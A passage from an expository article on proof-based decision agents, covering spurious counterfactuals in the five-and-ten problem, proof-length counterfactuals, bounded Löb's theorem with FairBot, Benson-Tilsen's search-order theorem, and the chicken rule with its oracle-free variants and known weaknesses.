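def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA is consistent: return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10": return 1
    return 2
```

Both programs need an oracle. PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0":

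1. Working in PA, suppose that A()=1 and U()≠0. Call this assumption H.
2. Action 1 pays 0 if PA is inconsistent, so under H, PA is consistent.
3. A takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10".
4. PA can verify that this search succeeds, so it also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10.
5. PA thus proves H. Since it is consistent, it doesn't refute H, which means that PA with H as an extra axiom is consistent.
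6. So PA with H as an extra axiom proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this.
7. PA therefore refutes H, which means that it proves "A()=1 implies U()=0".

PA doesn't prove the rival sentence "A()=1 implies U()≠0", because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Thus "A()=1 implies U()=0" has a proof and its rival has none, which is the largest possible gap. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, it would have gotten 0 if it had taken action 1. By similar reasoning, the conjecture also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

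*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that it would be surprising for a good account of counterfactuals to be *certain* that action 1 would have brought 0. One could object that our intuitions about such a strange case aren't worth much, but the post grants that a person might be unsure whether the action would have brought 10 or 0. It also identifies step 3 above as suspicious, because that step reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that must have caused it. This is valid logic, but it isn't how people think about what an action would lead to. In causal models, we evaluate an action by cutting its links to its own causes and following only its effects. Logic has no agreed equivalent of that cut, and a short proof can reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes.

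The post also has a version in which both sentences have proofs, but A searches only proofs of up to n symbols. The argument for the 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, because the argument uses n only as a written number. A million takes 20 binary digits and a billion takes 30, so raising the limit from one to the other barely lengthens the spurious proof. The sensible sentence, "A()=1 implies U()=10", can't have a proof within the limit, because the agent would find it and take action 1. PA can still prove this sentence through a computation showing that the agent takes action 2, but the proof must have more than n symbols, which means more than a billion when the limit is a billion. This is the kind of gap that Demski and Garrabrant describe, though here the universe is built around the consistency of PA rather than around slow code.

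A later proposal, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, starts from a set of assumptions S and compares how hard it is to prove a sentence φ and its negation from S. With d(φ) for the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, the score is:

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

If φ takes 100 symbols to prove and its negation takes 9,900, φ scores 0.99. The post treats this score as something like the probability that φ would hold if S held. The score is useful mainly when S is inconsistent, because every statement then has a proof and only the lengths differ.

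This change handles the counterexample. If S includes both "A()=1" and "PA is consistent", U()=10 follows directly from the code, while U()=0 requires a proof of Gödel's second theorem, so U()=10 gets a score near 1. The score also accounts reasonably well for how mathematicians can discuss what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since deriving a contradiction from that assumption takes a very long proof. It works less well for false assumptions that lead quickly to a contradiction.

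The post offered this only as a rule for an outside observer, and its author was "not very confident" that it was true as stated. An update at the top of *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* says that this version fails too and links to another counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* kept the idea and built proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. This gives a definite answer about what happens in an impossible world, but the counterexamples are a reason to doubt that a decision-maker should use that answer.

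### Limited provers are not immune

Löb's theorem, as usually stated, is about proofs of any length, but a real program stops searching after some number of symbols. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that the self-fulfilling arguments can still work under such a limit.

Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that depends on k. Critch's theorem is then:

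If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k.

The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough for the steps of Löb's argument to fit inside it. One of those steps goes from a proof of P to a proof that P is provable, and the second proof may be longer than the first. Critch expects it to be longer by at most a constant factor in a well-designed theorem prover. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k because, as in the bounded counterexample, k appears in the argument only as a number. The argument therefore takes about log k symbols, and a limit of k symbols is more than enough once k is large.

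Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. If there is a proof within the limit that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate, and from this Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do. Every one of them either answered that each copy would wait for the other until both ran out of proofs and defected, or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

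The theorem also applies to the agent in *Embedded Agency*. The earlier argument still shows that the spurious sentence is true if it is provable in at most k symbols. When the limit k is above some threshold, PA therefore proves the sentence, and the agent takes the 5. When k is very small, the agent finds no proof and takes the 10 by default. More computing power makes this agent choose worse, whereas Slepnev's 2010 agent, which uses the honest proof, needs a large limit to choose well.

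*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces the bounded theorem's assumption of a constant factor with a proved polynomial bound. The polynomial bound is weaker but sufficient, since any polynomial in log k still grows more slowly than k. The paper uses this result to show that two copies of a program much like FairBot cooperate above some limit.

Nobody knows how high that limit has to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and calls for a bound with explicit constants, which would show how high a limit is sufficient, whereas the theorem shows only that some limit is. As a first step, it suggests running a limited proof search in a weak formal system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Without such figures, there is no way to tell whether a limit of a million symbols is high enough.

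## Predicting the choice from the order in which outcomes are tried

When an agent has a provability oracle, the only search order is the order in which it asks the oracle questions. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen proves that for a simple class of these agents, an observer who knows the payoffs and the first question about each action can predict the choice by comparing a few numbers, without searching for proofs.

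### The agent and its universe

The agent has finitely many actions, numbered from 1 to n. For each action, it has a list of the possible utilities in the order it will test them. The lists can differ between actions and can be infinitely long.

```
def A():
    for each action a from 1 to n:
        for each utility u on the list for a, in order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                record u for a
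                go on to the next action
    find the largest utility on record
    return the highest-numbered action that has it
```

This is close to the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Slepnev's agent begins with the chicken rule, which has it immediately take any action that PA proves it won't take. It then looks for "some utility value" for each action, in no particular order. Benson-Tilsen drops the first step and fixes the order, so we can see what the order does when the agent has no other protection.

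The last line of the code is the tie-break.

Benson-Tilsen assumes that utility depends only on the agent's action, so different programs that return the same action get the same utility. Such a decision problem is extensional (Benson-Tilsen's word is "behavioral"). Benson-Tilsen also assumes that the universe is transparent, meaning that PA proves the honest consequence statement for every action. The two bills satisfy both assumptions. So does Newcomb's problem when the prediction is another call to A, because PA can then prove both payoffs from the code.

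Transparency also guarantees that the agent finishes. Each action's true utility is on that action's list, and the oracle will answer yes when the agent reaches that value, if it hasn't already done so for an earlier one.

### Only the first guess matters

The first utility on an action's list is the agent's first guess for that action. Benson-Tilsen's first lemma is that the agent always records either the first guess or the true outcome.

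Suppose the agent is working through the list for the 10-dollar bill, which runs 0, 5, 10. If the oracle says no to 0 and to 5, the agent reaches 10 and records the true outcome. If the oracle says yes to a wrong utility, such as 5, then PA proves two different utilities for the 10. PA therefore proves "A()≠10", which makes every consequence statement about the 10 provable, including the one with 0. Since the agent asks about 0 first, it gets a yes there and never reaches 5.

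The rest of the list therefore makes no difference. An agent that tests 0, 5, 10 makes the same choice as one that tests 0, 10, 5. This argument also works within PA, and the main proof depends on that.

### The safe action

The theorem is about pairs of utilities that belong to different actions, and it has to take the tie-break into account. Say that one utility *beats* another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. Write u(a) for the true outcome of action a and f(a) for its first guess. Benson-Tilsen's definitions are then:

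- Action a is **above** action b if u(a) beats u(b). Otherwise it is **below** b.
- Action a **dominates** action b if u(a) and f(a) both beat f(b).
- Action a is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

Whether one action is above another depends only on their real payoffs, while domination ignores the real payoff of the losing action. If PA proved that the agent won't take b, the oracle would answer yes to the first question about b, and the agent would record f(b). For a, the agent records either u(a) or f(a), and if a dominates b, both of these beat f(b). So a proof that the agent avoids b would lead it to avoid b, and by Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent avoids b.

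The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and the agent takes it. To prove this, let a be the action the agent takes. The agent must have recorded u(a) for a, since any other record would mean that PA had proved something false about the action the agent takes.

First, no action dominates a:

1. Suppose that some action b dominates a. Reason inside PA, and suppose that "A()≠a" is provable.
2. The agent then records f(a) for a. By the lemma, it records u(b) or f(b) for b, and both beat f(a). So it doesn't take a.
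3. PA has now proved □(A()≠a) → A()≠a. By Löb's theorem, it proves A()≠a.
4. But the agent takes a, so PA has proved something false. Since PA is sound, no such b exists.

Second, a dominates every action above it:

1. Let b be above a. The agent can't have recorded u(b), because u(b) beats u(a) and the agent would have passed over a. So it recorded f(b), and u(a) beats f(b), because the agent took a.
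2. That is half of domination. For the other half, suppose that f(a) doesn't beat f(b), so that f(b) beats f(a).
3. The agent recorded f(b) because a certain proof exists. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that the agent records f(b) for b.
4. Reason inside PA again, and suppose that "A()≠a" is provable. The agent then records f(a) for a. Since f(b) beats it, the agent doesn't take a.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()≠a, which is false. So f(a) does beat f(b), and a dominates b.

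The action a that the agent takes is therefore safe. No other action b can be safe, because either b is above a and a dominates b, or b is below a and b fails to dominate a.

Both halves assume that PA is sound, which PA can't prove. Someone outside the system who trusts PA can use the theorem to predict the agent's choice, but the agent can't necessarily derive its own choice the same way.

### Finding the safe action in one pass

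Any two actions can be compared directly, without checking the definition of safety for every action separately. If one dominates the other, it wins. If neither does, the one above wins. Two actions can't dominate each other, because each action's first guess would have to beat the other's.

Benson-Tilsen shows that this comparison is transitive, so if a wins against b and b wins against c, then a wins against c. The easiest case is when both wins come from domination, because then u(a) and f(a) beat f(b), and f(b) beats f(c), so a dominates c. Transitivity makes it possible to find the safe action in one pass, by comparing each action with the winner so far and keeping the winner. This takes n−1 comparisons for n actions and uses only the true outcomes, the first guesses and the numbering.

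For the two bills, the 10 is above the 5, so the agent takes the 5 only if the 5 dominates the 10. With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible outcomes, the choices are:

| First guess for the 5 | First guess for the 10 | Choice if the 10 has the higher number | Choice if the 5 has the higher number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
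| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| any | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second row describes the agent that produced the five-and-ten problem. The true outcome of taking the 5 is 5, and the agent's first guess for it is also 5. Both are higher than its first guess for taking the 10, which is 0.

In the first row, both first guesses are 0, so the numbering alone decides. Renumbering is harmless when two actions are equally good, but here the payoffs differ. If the 5 has the higher number, it wins the tie and dominates the 10, and the agent loses 5 dollars because of how someone numbered the bills. If the 10 has the higher number, the agent takes the 10, but its reasoning is no better. PA proves that the agent won't take the 5, and the agent records a spurious value of 0 for that bill, which does no damage only because the 5 is the worse action.

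When both first guesses are 10, the 5 can't dominate the 10, because its true outcome of 5 doesn't beat 10. The agent takes the 10 under either numbering.

The first three rows also show that repairing such an agent piecemeal can make its choice worse. Suppose the 10 has the higher number and both first guesses are 0, so the agent chooses correctly. Raising only the first guess for the 5, from 0 to 10, makes it choose the 5. A more optimistic first guess protects its own action, but it can also lead the agent to choose that action over a better one.

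If every action has the same first guess c, the theorem implies that the agent takes the highest-numbered action that yields at least c, or the best action if none does. This is because an action that yields at least c dominates every lower-numbered action, while one that yields less dominates none. The agent therefore behaves as a satisficer whenever some action reaches c, although it contains no instruction to settle for "good enough".

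A programmer might well have the agent test utilities from lowest to highest, the usual way to loop over numbers. The agent then starts with the worst possible outcome, and every action yields at least that much utility. Such an agent always takes the last action on its list, whatever the payoffs are. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it cooperates if "cooperate" comes last and defects otherwise.

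### Three bills

Suppose bills 1, 2 and 3 are worth 5, 10 and 20 dollars, and the first guesses for them are 20, 20 and 0.

| Action | Number | True outcome | First guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| take the 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| take the 20 | 3 | 20 | 0 |

The pass starts with the 5 and the 10. Neither payoff beats a first guess of 20, so neither option dominates the other, and the agent keeps the 10 for its higher real payoff. The agent then compares the 10 with the 20. The 10's true outcome of 10 and first guess of 20 both beat 0, so the 10 dominates the 20 and the agent takes the 10.

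The agent would still take the 10 if a million-dollar bill replaced the 20 and the first guesses stayed the same, because the comparison doesn't use the real payoff of a dominated action. Raising the first guess for the 20 to 9 wouldn't change the choice either, but raising it to 10 would make the agent take the 20, because the 10-dollar payoff would then only tie with that guess, and the tie goes to the higher number.

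### Which first guesses always work

A designer who knows the payoffs can choose first guesses that fit them, but then hardly needs the agent. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which first guesses guarantee the best available result when the designer knows only the possible actions and outcomes.

One solution is to make every first guess ∞, a symbol for a value larger than any possible utility. No true outcome exceeds ∞, so no action dominates any other. The agent then prefers the action with the better real payoff in every comparison, so it takes the best action. For the two bills, 11 would work as well as ∞.

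If there is a largest possible outcome, it is also a suitable first guess for every action. An action can then be dominated only by one whose true outcome equals that maximum, so the agent does no worse by choosing the dominating action.

The agent is guaranteed the best result only if every action's first guess is at least as high as every possible outcome. Let b be the action with the lowest first guess, after the tie-break, and suppose that some possible outcome y is higher than f(b). In a universe where another action, a, yields y, u(a) is higher than f(b), and f(a) also beats f(b) because f(b) is the lowest first guess. So a dominates b, and the agent won't take b however much it yields. If b yields more than y, the agent misses the best result.

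The last step of this proof needs an outcome higher than y to be possible, so there is a small exception when there are only finitely many outcomes. The highest-numbered action can then have the second-best outcome as its first guess without any loss. A lower-numbered action would need a true outcome strictly above the second-best to dominate it, and so would already yield the maximum. With outcomes 0, 5 and 10, for example, first guesses of 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2 are always good enough. The exception depends on the tie-break and applies only to the highest-numbered action, so it hardly affects the point of the corollary.

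Benson-Tilsen titles the corollary "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win" because a first guess of ∞ has much the same effect as the chicken rule. PA can prove "A()=a implies U()=∞" only by proving that the agent doesn't take a, so the agent in effect first checks, for each action, whether it provably avoids that action. The title is broader than the result, because the corollary only compares agents that run the same code with different lists. A quite different design might also do well. In the discussion, Benson-Tilsen more cautiously calls the paper "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to restrict what they know about themselves.

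### Agents and universes outside the theorem

The theorem depends on the oracle because, in the lemma, the agent gets a yes to its first guess whenever a vacuous proof exists, however long that proof is. The agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe generates proofs one by one, and first guesses alone don't determine what such an agent does.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem could be a starting point for a similar result about limited agents. However, FairBot searches for a proof of only one sentence, while Benson-Tilsen's agent compares the results of many searches. A bounded proof would therefore also have to track which searches finish in time. That requires knowing how much longer the proofs become with each use of Löb's theorem, which is part of the open problem in *Math for AI safety*.

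The agent must also know its own search order, meaning that PA can work out the first guesses from the agent's code. The abstract that MIRI published with the paper in October 2014 limits the result to agents whose order is simple and who know it. A small change to the agent in the second row of the table shows that this condition matters. The changed agent still has 5 as its first guess for the 5, but it begins the list for the 10 by asking the oracle whether PA proves 0=1. Its first guess for the 10 is 10 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no.

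The agent takes the 10, although by the table it should take the 5. PA is consistent, so the first guess is really 0, but PA can't prove this because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA can prove that if it is inconsistent, the agent takes the 10, since the oracle would then say yes to everything and the agent would record 5 for one bill and 10 for the other. If PA also proved "A()≠10", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So PA doesn't prove "A()≠10", and the only provable utility for the 10 is the true one.

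The agent here does better because PA can't prove what the agent's first guess is. But leaving the exact guess unproved isn't always enough. If PA could prove only that the first guess for the 10 was either 0 or 1, the agent would still take the 5, because 5 is more than either.

The assumptions about the universe exclude some of the situations that motivated these agents. Soares and Fallenstein point out that proof-based agents have trouble in worlds with chance events, where there may be no proof that an action leads to a particular outcome. The same can happen when other agents search for proofs about what this one will do, because PA may be too weak to settle what those searches find. Such a universe isn't transparent. Some action may have no provable utility, and if the list of utilities is infinite, Benson-Tilsen's agent could test them forever.

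## The chicken rule

Optimistic first guesses protect Benson-Tilsen's agent because they make it check, in effect, whether it provably avoids each action. The chicken rule makes this check an explicit first step. Before the agent considers any utilities, it queries the oracle about whether PA proves "A()≠a" for each action a. If the oracle returns yes for some action, the agent immediately takes that action.

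The name refers to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here the agent threatens its own proof system, PA. If PA ever proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it, and PA has proved a falsehood.

Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011, during discussions of agents without oracles on a decision theory mailing list. His wording was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result there. Slepnev published this result as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

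### Only the honest statements are left

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, where action 1 takes only the second box and action 2 takes both:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2

def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A()≠a": return a
    for each action a:
        find some u where PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
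        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the largest u
```

The agent takes one box, and the proof is short:

1. PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Both follow from the code of U, whatever A does.
2. Suppose that PA also proves a different utility for action 1, such as "A()=1 implies U()=42". Together with the honest statement, this rules out action 1, so PA proves "A()≠1".
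3. The first loop then finds at least one action that PA says the agent won't take, and the agent takes it. So PA has proved something false.
4. PA is sound, so this can't happen. The same argument works for action 2.

The agent therefore records 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking two. The order in which it tests the utilities doesn't matter, because only one utility per action gets a yes.

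The chicken rule breaks the derivation of the five-and-ten problem at line 8, which says that if PA proves the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. Under the rule, a proof that the agent takes the 5 is also a proof that it doesn't take the 10, which makes it take the 10 if PA is consistent. Löb's theorem needs line 8 as its premise, so it can't be applied.

One reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* thought that the result undermines itself. If we have proved that the agent takes one box, the reader reasoned, we have also proved that it doesn't take two, so the rule should make it take two. But the rule is about proofs in PA, and our argument isn't a proof in PA because it assumes that PA is sound. The argument does work in a stronger system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

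Another reader doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call the oracle. No oracle can answer every such question, but this agent only asks whether a search through PA's proofs would ever succeed. Slepnev added that PA needs to assume very little about the oracle for the proof to work, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote the construction out in full, using formulas of arithmetic instead of programs. The agent has two actions, "cooperate" and "defect", and after the chicken step it cooperates if cooperating is provably better and defects otherwise. A lopsided default like this makes the agent in *Embedded Agency* fail, but with the chicken step it causes no failure in the cases Nisan checked. The agent takes the better action in a simple choice, cooperates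 with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, and still reaches the good outcome when the two actions swap roles.

### Why the rule never fires

If PA is sound, the chicken rule never determines the agent's action. The rule still affects what PA can prove about the agent, because those proofs have to take all of the agent's code into account. Without the rule, PA may be able to prove that the agent takes the 5.

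Soundness is a strong assumption, and consistency is enough for the first action that the agent checks. Suppose PA proves "A()≠a" for that action. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent's code then makes it take a, so PA also proves "A()=a", which contradicts the assumption that PA is consistent.

Now suppose PA proves "A()≠b" for an action b that comes second. PA can again prove that this proof exists, but this shows only that the agent takes b unless the check on a succeeded. Since PA also proves that the agent doesn't take b, it proves that the check on a succeeded and therefore, by the previous argument, that PA is inconsistent. PA thus proves its own inconsistency, which is possible for a consistent system but not for a sound one.

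An example of such a system is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but adding it doesn't produce a contradiction. An agent that uses this system instead of PA does trigger the rule. The system proves that everything is provable, so it proves that the agent's first check succeeds and that the agent takes the first action. It therefore proves that the agent won't take the second. In fact the first check fails and the second succeeds, so the agent takes the second action regardless of its payoff, even if that action is taking the 5-dollar bill.

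According to Nisan, the rule never fires for an agent with two actions if PA remains consistent after we add the axiom "PA is consistent". This condition is weaker than soundness.

Taking an action because one provably won't take it seems perverse. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a milder rule, which is to strike out any action that PA proves the agent won't take and choose the best of the rest. Nesov objected that this is fatalism. If PA proves that the agent takes some action, only that action remains, and the agent takes it without comparing it with any other.

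The objection is stronger than it may look, because the milder agent always takes its default action. It needs a default action d in case the rule strikes out everything. If PA proves that the agent takes d, the rule strikes out every other action. The agent then takes d, either because it is the only action left or because it is the default. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes d. An agent with the 5 as its default therefore takes the 5.

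### Versions without an oracle

If a program halts, PA can prove what it returns by following its steps one at a time. An agent without an oracle therefore can't make its choice unprovable. Nesov pointed out in 2012 that the agent doesn't need its choice to be unprovable, as long as it doesn't find the proof before it acts.

His "finite diagonal step" is for an agent that reads proofs in order of length. Let L be long enough to fit both honest proofs. Once the agent has read all proofs of up to L symbols, it will have a utility for every action, so it only has to protect itself until then. Before comparing anything, it reads every proof up to some threshold length, and if one of them proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action.

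A threshold of L would stop the agent from predicting its own choice too early, but excluding every spurious proof requires a threshold a little above 2L. Suppose L is 1,000 symbols and there is a spurious proof of 900 symbols that taking one box yields 0. Combining this with the honest proof gives a proof of "A()≠1" with about 1,900 symbols, plus a few lines to connect them. With a threshold of 2,100, the agent would find this proof and take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So no spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer exists, and the agent finds only honest proofs before it decides.

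The designer has to know L in advance. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, where the honest proofs don't mention the agent's code. But the commenter endoself noticed that the threshold is part of that code, so raising it may lengthen proofs about the agent and so increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said that L has to be an upper bound that still holds after the threshold is raised. This problem is most likely when an honest proof has to show that a differently written program returns the same action as the agent.

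Slepnev's version from the same month doesn't need to know L, because it searches first and checks afterwards:

1. Read proofs until there is a consequence statement for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found so far. Look for proofs of "A()≠a" shorter than 10^L, and take a if there is one.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the largest utility from step 1.

Suppose step 1 finds a spurious proof that taking the 10-dollar bill yields 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so this one is probably longer than the code of U. If so, 10^L symbols is ample room for the correct proof that taking the bill yields 10, and for the disproof of "A()=10" that follows from the two proofs together. Step 2 would find that disproof and the agent would take the 10. A sound system rules this out, because it can't disprove a true statement. The limit is absurdly large, since for an L of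 100 it is more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Slepnev thought a limit of L+1 would probably be enough in practice, and that the huge one mostly made the agent easier to reason about.

The guarantee fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than honest ones. If the spurious proof has 1,000 symbols and the honest one has more than 10^1000, step 2 doesn't search far enough to bring them into conflict. A slow calculation in one branch of U, as in Slepnev's padded universe, can make an honest proof this long. Step 2 still catches any spurious proof that first proves "A()≠10", since that disproof is part of the proof and so no longer than L. Only a spurious proof that works some other way could go undetected. Slepnev suspected that someone could build a universe with such a proof, but he hadn't found one.

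*Threatening to do the impossible: A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023) also arrived at the rule independently, presenting it as an application of a trick by the logician J. Barkley Rosser. A later edit to the post credits the earlier work, after Nesov pointed it out. This agent does both searches at once. For each action, it reads proofs of length 0, 1, 2 and so on, until some length yields a consequence statement. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action. So if the shortest proof of a consequence statement about an action has n symbols, PA has no proof of n symbols or fewer that the agent avoids the action. PA's consistency is enough to guarantee this for every action on the list, because each check is finite and PA can verify its result.

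This is a weaker guarantee than the other two. Suppose a spurious proof of 1,000 symbols reaches its conclusion without first ruling out the action, and the honest proof has 1,500 symbols. Together they give a disproof about 2,500 symbols long. Nesov's threshold would be above 3,000 and Slepnev's limit would be 10^1000, so both agents would find it, but the 2023 agent stops searching at 1,000. The post acknowledges this gap and suggests searching somewhat further, for example another 100 symbols.

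It also offers a tongue-in-cheek version for people, in which anyone who concludes that they definitely wouldn't do something must do it immediately. It advises drawing up a list of acceptable options first, a sensible precaution that points to a real weakness of the rule. The proof that the rule never fires assumes a reasoner that makes no false deductions about itself. A person, or a program with one wrong axiom, may well "prove" that it would never do something terrible, and the rule would then make it do that thing.

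### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen isn't wholly satisfied with the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose. If PA proved that the agent takes the 10, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and the rule would then make the agent take the 5. So PA can't prove even that the agent makes the right choice, although the agent does make it.

Restrictions like this also appear outside work on proof-based agents. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, analysed two paradoxes about choosing and proposed a principle that forbids circularity in choices, much as Bertrand Russell and others had forbidden it in logic. The principle has consequences for what an agent may predict about its own choices. This doesn't make Slepnev's code more attractive, but it suggests that the restriction is more than a quirk of that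 code.

An observer with a stronger proof system can still predict the agent. As Nesov stressed, the rule blocks only unconditional predictions, such as "A cooperates". A conditional prediction such as "if A cooperates, so does B" can remain provable, and two agents in the prisoner's dilemma need only conditional predictions to cooperate.

Nesov hoped to use this difference in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent is much more powerful than the predictor. Such an agent can simulate the predictor, see what is in the boxes and take both, so the weak predictor has to expect that and leaves the second box empty. His idea was to extend the rule to the predictor. The predictor expects one box only if it can prove that the agent takes one. The agent takes both boxes if it finds out within M steps that the predictor expects one. In a sound system the agent shouldn't be able to find this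 out within M steps, and its behaviour might then be simple enough for the predictor to work out.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would just conclude that the agent takes both boxes. Nesov answered that the agent would decide early, based on a conditional proof, and never run the full simulation. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way. Nesov had no general answer, and he listed how to prove that both programs settle on one box as an open problem.

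Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. It might, because PA easily proves that the one-line program "return 10" gets 10 dollars but can't prove that an agent with the rule takes the 10. So an agent that judges its options by what PA proves about them may find a proof in favour of replacing itself with the one-line program, and none in favour of staying as it is. The replacement does no harm in this one choice, but "return 10" is useless in the next problem, where the best action may be different.

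### The order of the checks

The chicken step goes through the actions one at a time, and their order can matter. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had argued that it doesn't, because the rule fires only if the system is unsound, but a counterexample appeared on Less Wrong in March 2013.

Two agents, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. They run the same code, except that A checks "defect" first in its chicken step and B checks "cooperate" first.

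1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each agent would take whichever action it checks first. A would defect, B would cooperate, and they would get 3 and 0. PA can prove this if-then statement from the code.
2. Suppose PA proves that defecting brings A some amount other than 3. Given step 1, PA has then proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. So A can't record any utility for defecting except 3. In the same way, B can't record any utility for cooperating except 0.
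3. Suppose A finds a utility for both of its actions. Cooperating never brings more than 2, so A defects. PA is sound, so A really gets 3, which means that B cooperates.
4. But B has at most a 0 on record for cooperating, and defecting always brings at least 1. So B doesn't cooperate.

Step 3 is therefore wrong, and A gives up after failing to find a utility for one of its actions. Two copies that check the actions in the *same* order cooperate.

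The chicken rule is never triggered in this argument. Cooperation fails because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, and the order of each agent's checks determines what it would do in that case. The choice between the two bills is unaffected, since the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars whether or not PA is consistent. The problem arises when something else in the universe also acts on what PA proves. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to let agents recognise their own copies, since a harmless-looking difference in one loop is enough to prevent cooperation.

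### Proofs about something other than the action

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious reasoning can get around the rule through things that accompany the choice. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before choosing it, and suppose that brain scans let us prove it will picture a 5. Taking the 10 would mean picturing a 10. So if it takes the 10, it pictures both a 5 and a 10, and from that contradiction we can prove that the 10 has any payoff we like. Nobody has proved anything about the action itself, so the rule supposedly isn't triggered. One reader thought that the pictured number was just a mental quirk, but the post also has a version with a perfect predictor, where we prove what the predictor will predict.

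This objection fails against the agent with an oracle. If assuming "A()=10" leads to a contradiction, then "A()≠10" is provable, and the oracle returns yes even if no one has written the proof down. The chicken rule would then apply, so a sound system can't contain the proof about the pictured number. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable to the objection, because the disproof of the action is somewhat longer than the proofs it comes from. Nesov's threshold allows for this extra length, but the 2023 agent may not.

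The post's more general complaint is that the rule is a hack that avoids one particular contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. This is harder to answer. Nesov at first hoped the rule would provide such an explanation, because it guarantees that for every action a, PA stays consistent if we add "A()=a" as an axiom, so there is a consistent theory of what follows from each action. He soon found this less interesting than he had expected, because one could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. Later work on a version of the agent without an explicit rule also showed that consistent theories can be wrong about what an action would bring about.

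### Utilities that the agent can't compare

The last line of Slepnev's agent picks the largest utility, so the agent must be able to tell which of two numbers is larger. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this works for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general. A real number can have many descriptions, and even an oracle can't always tell whether two of them are equal. Which of two descriptions gives the larger number may even depend on the value of A().

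The post's fix removes the chicken rule and the oracle. The agent spends a fixed time collecting proofs of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least u", where u is a fraction, and takes the action with the largest u. If one action gives a utility of π and the other gives 3, the agent will eventually prove that the first gives at least 3.14. As in Slepnev's 2010 model, spurious proofs can't mislead the agent if PA is sound and the time limit is long enough.

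A reader proposed that the agent narrow upper and lower bounds on each action's utility and act as soon as the ranges no longer overlap. On its own, this method fails in Newcomb's problem. If the agent found an early proof that it won't take one box, it could set both bounds on the one-box payoff to 0, and it would then take both boxes for 1,000. With the chicken rule added, the method works without a time limit, which the post's author at first doubted but then conceded. But if two actions have exactly equal payoffs, their ranges always overlap, so the agent would never choose between them.

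### Stand-in agents

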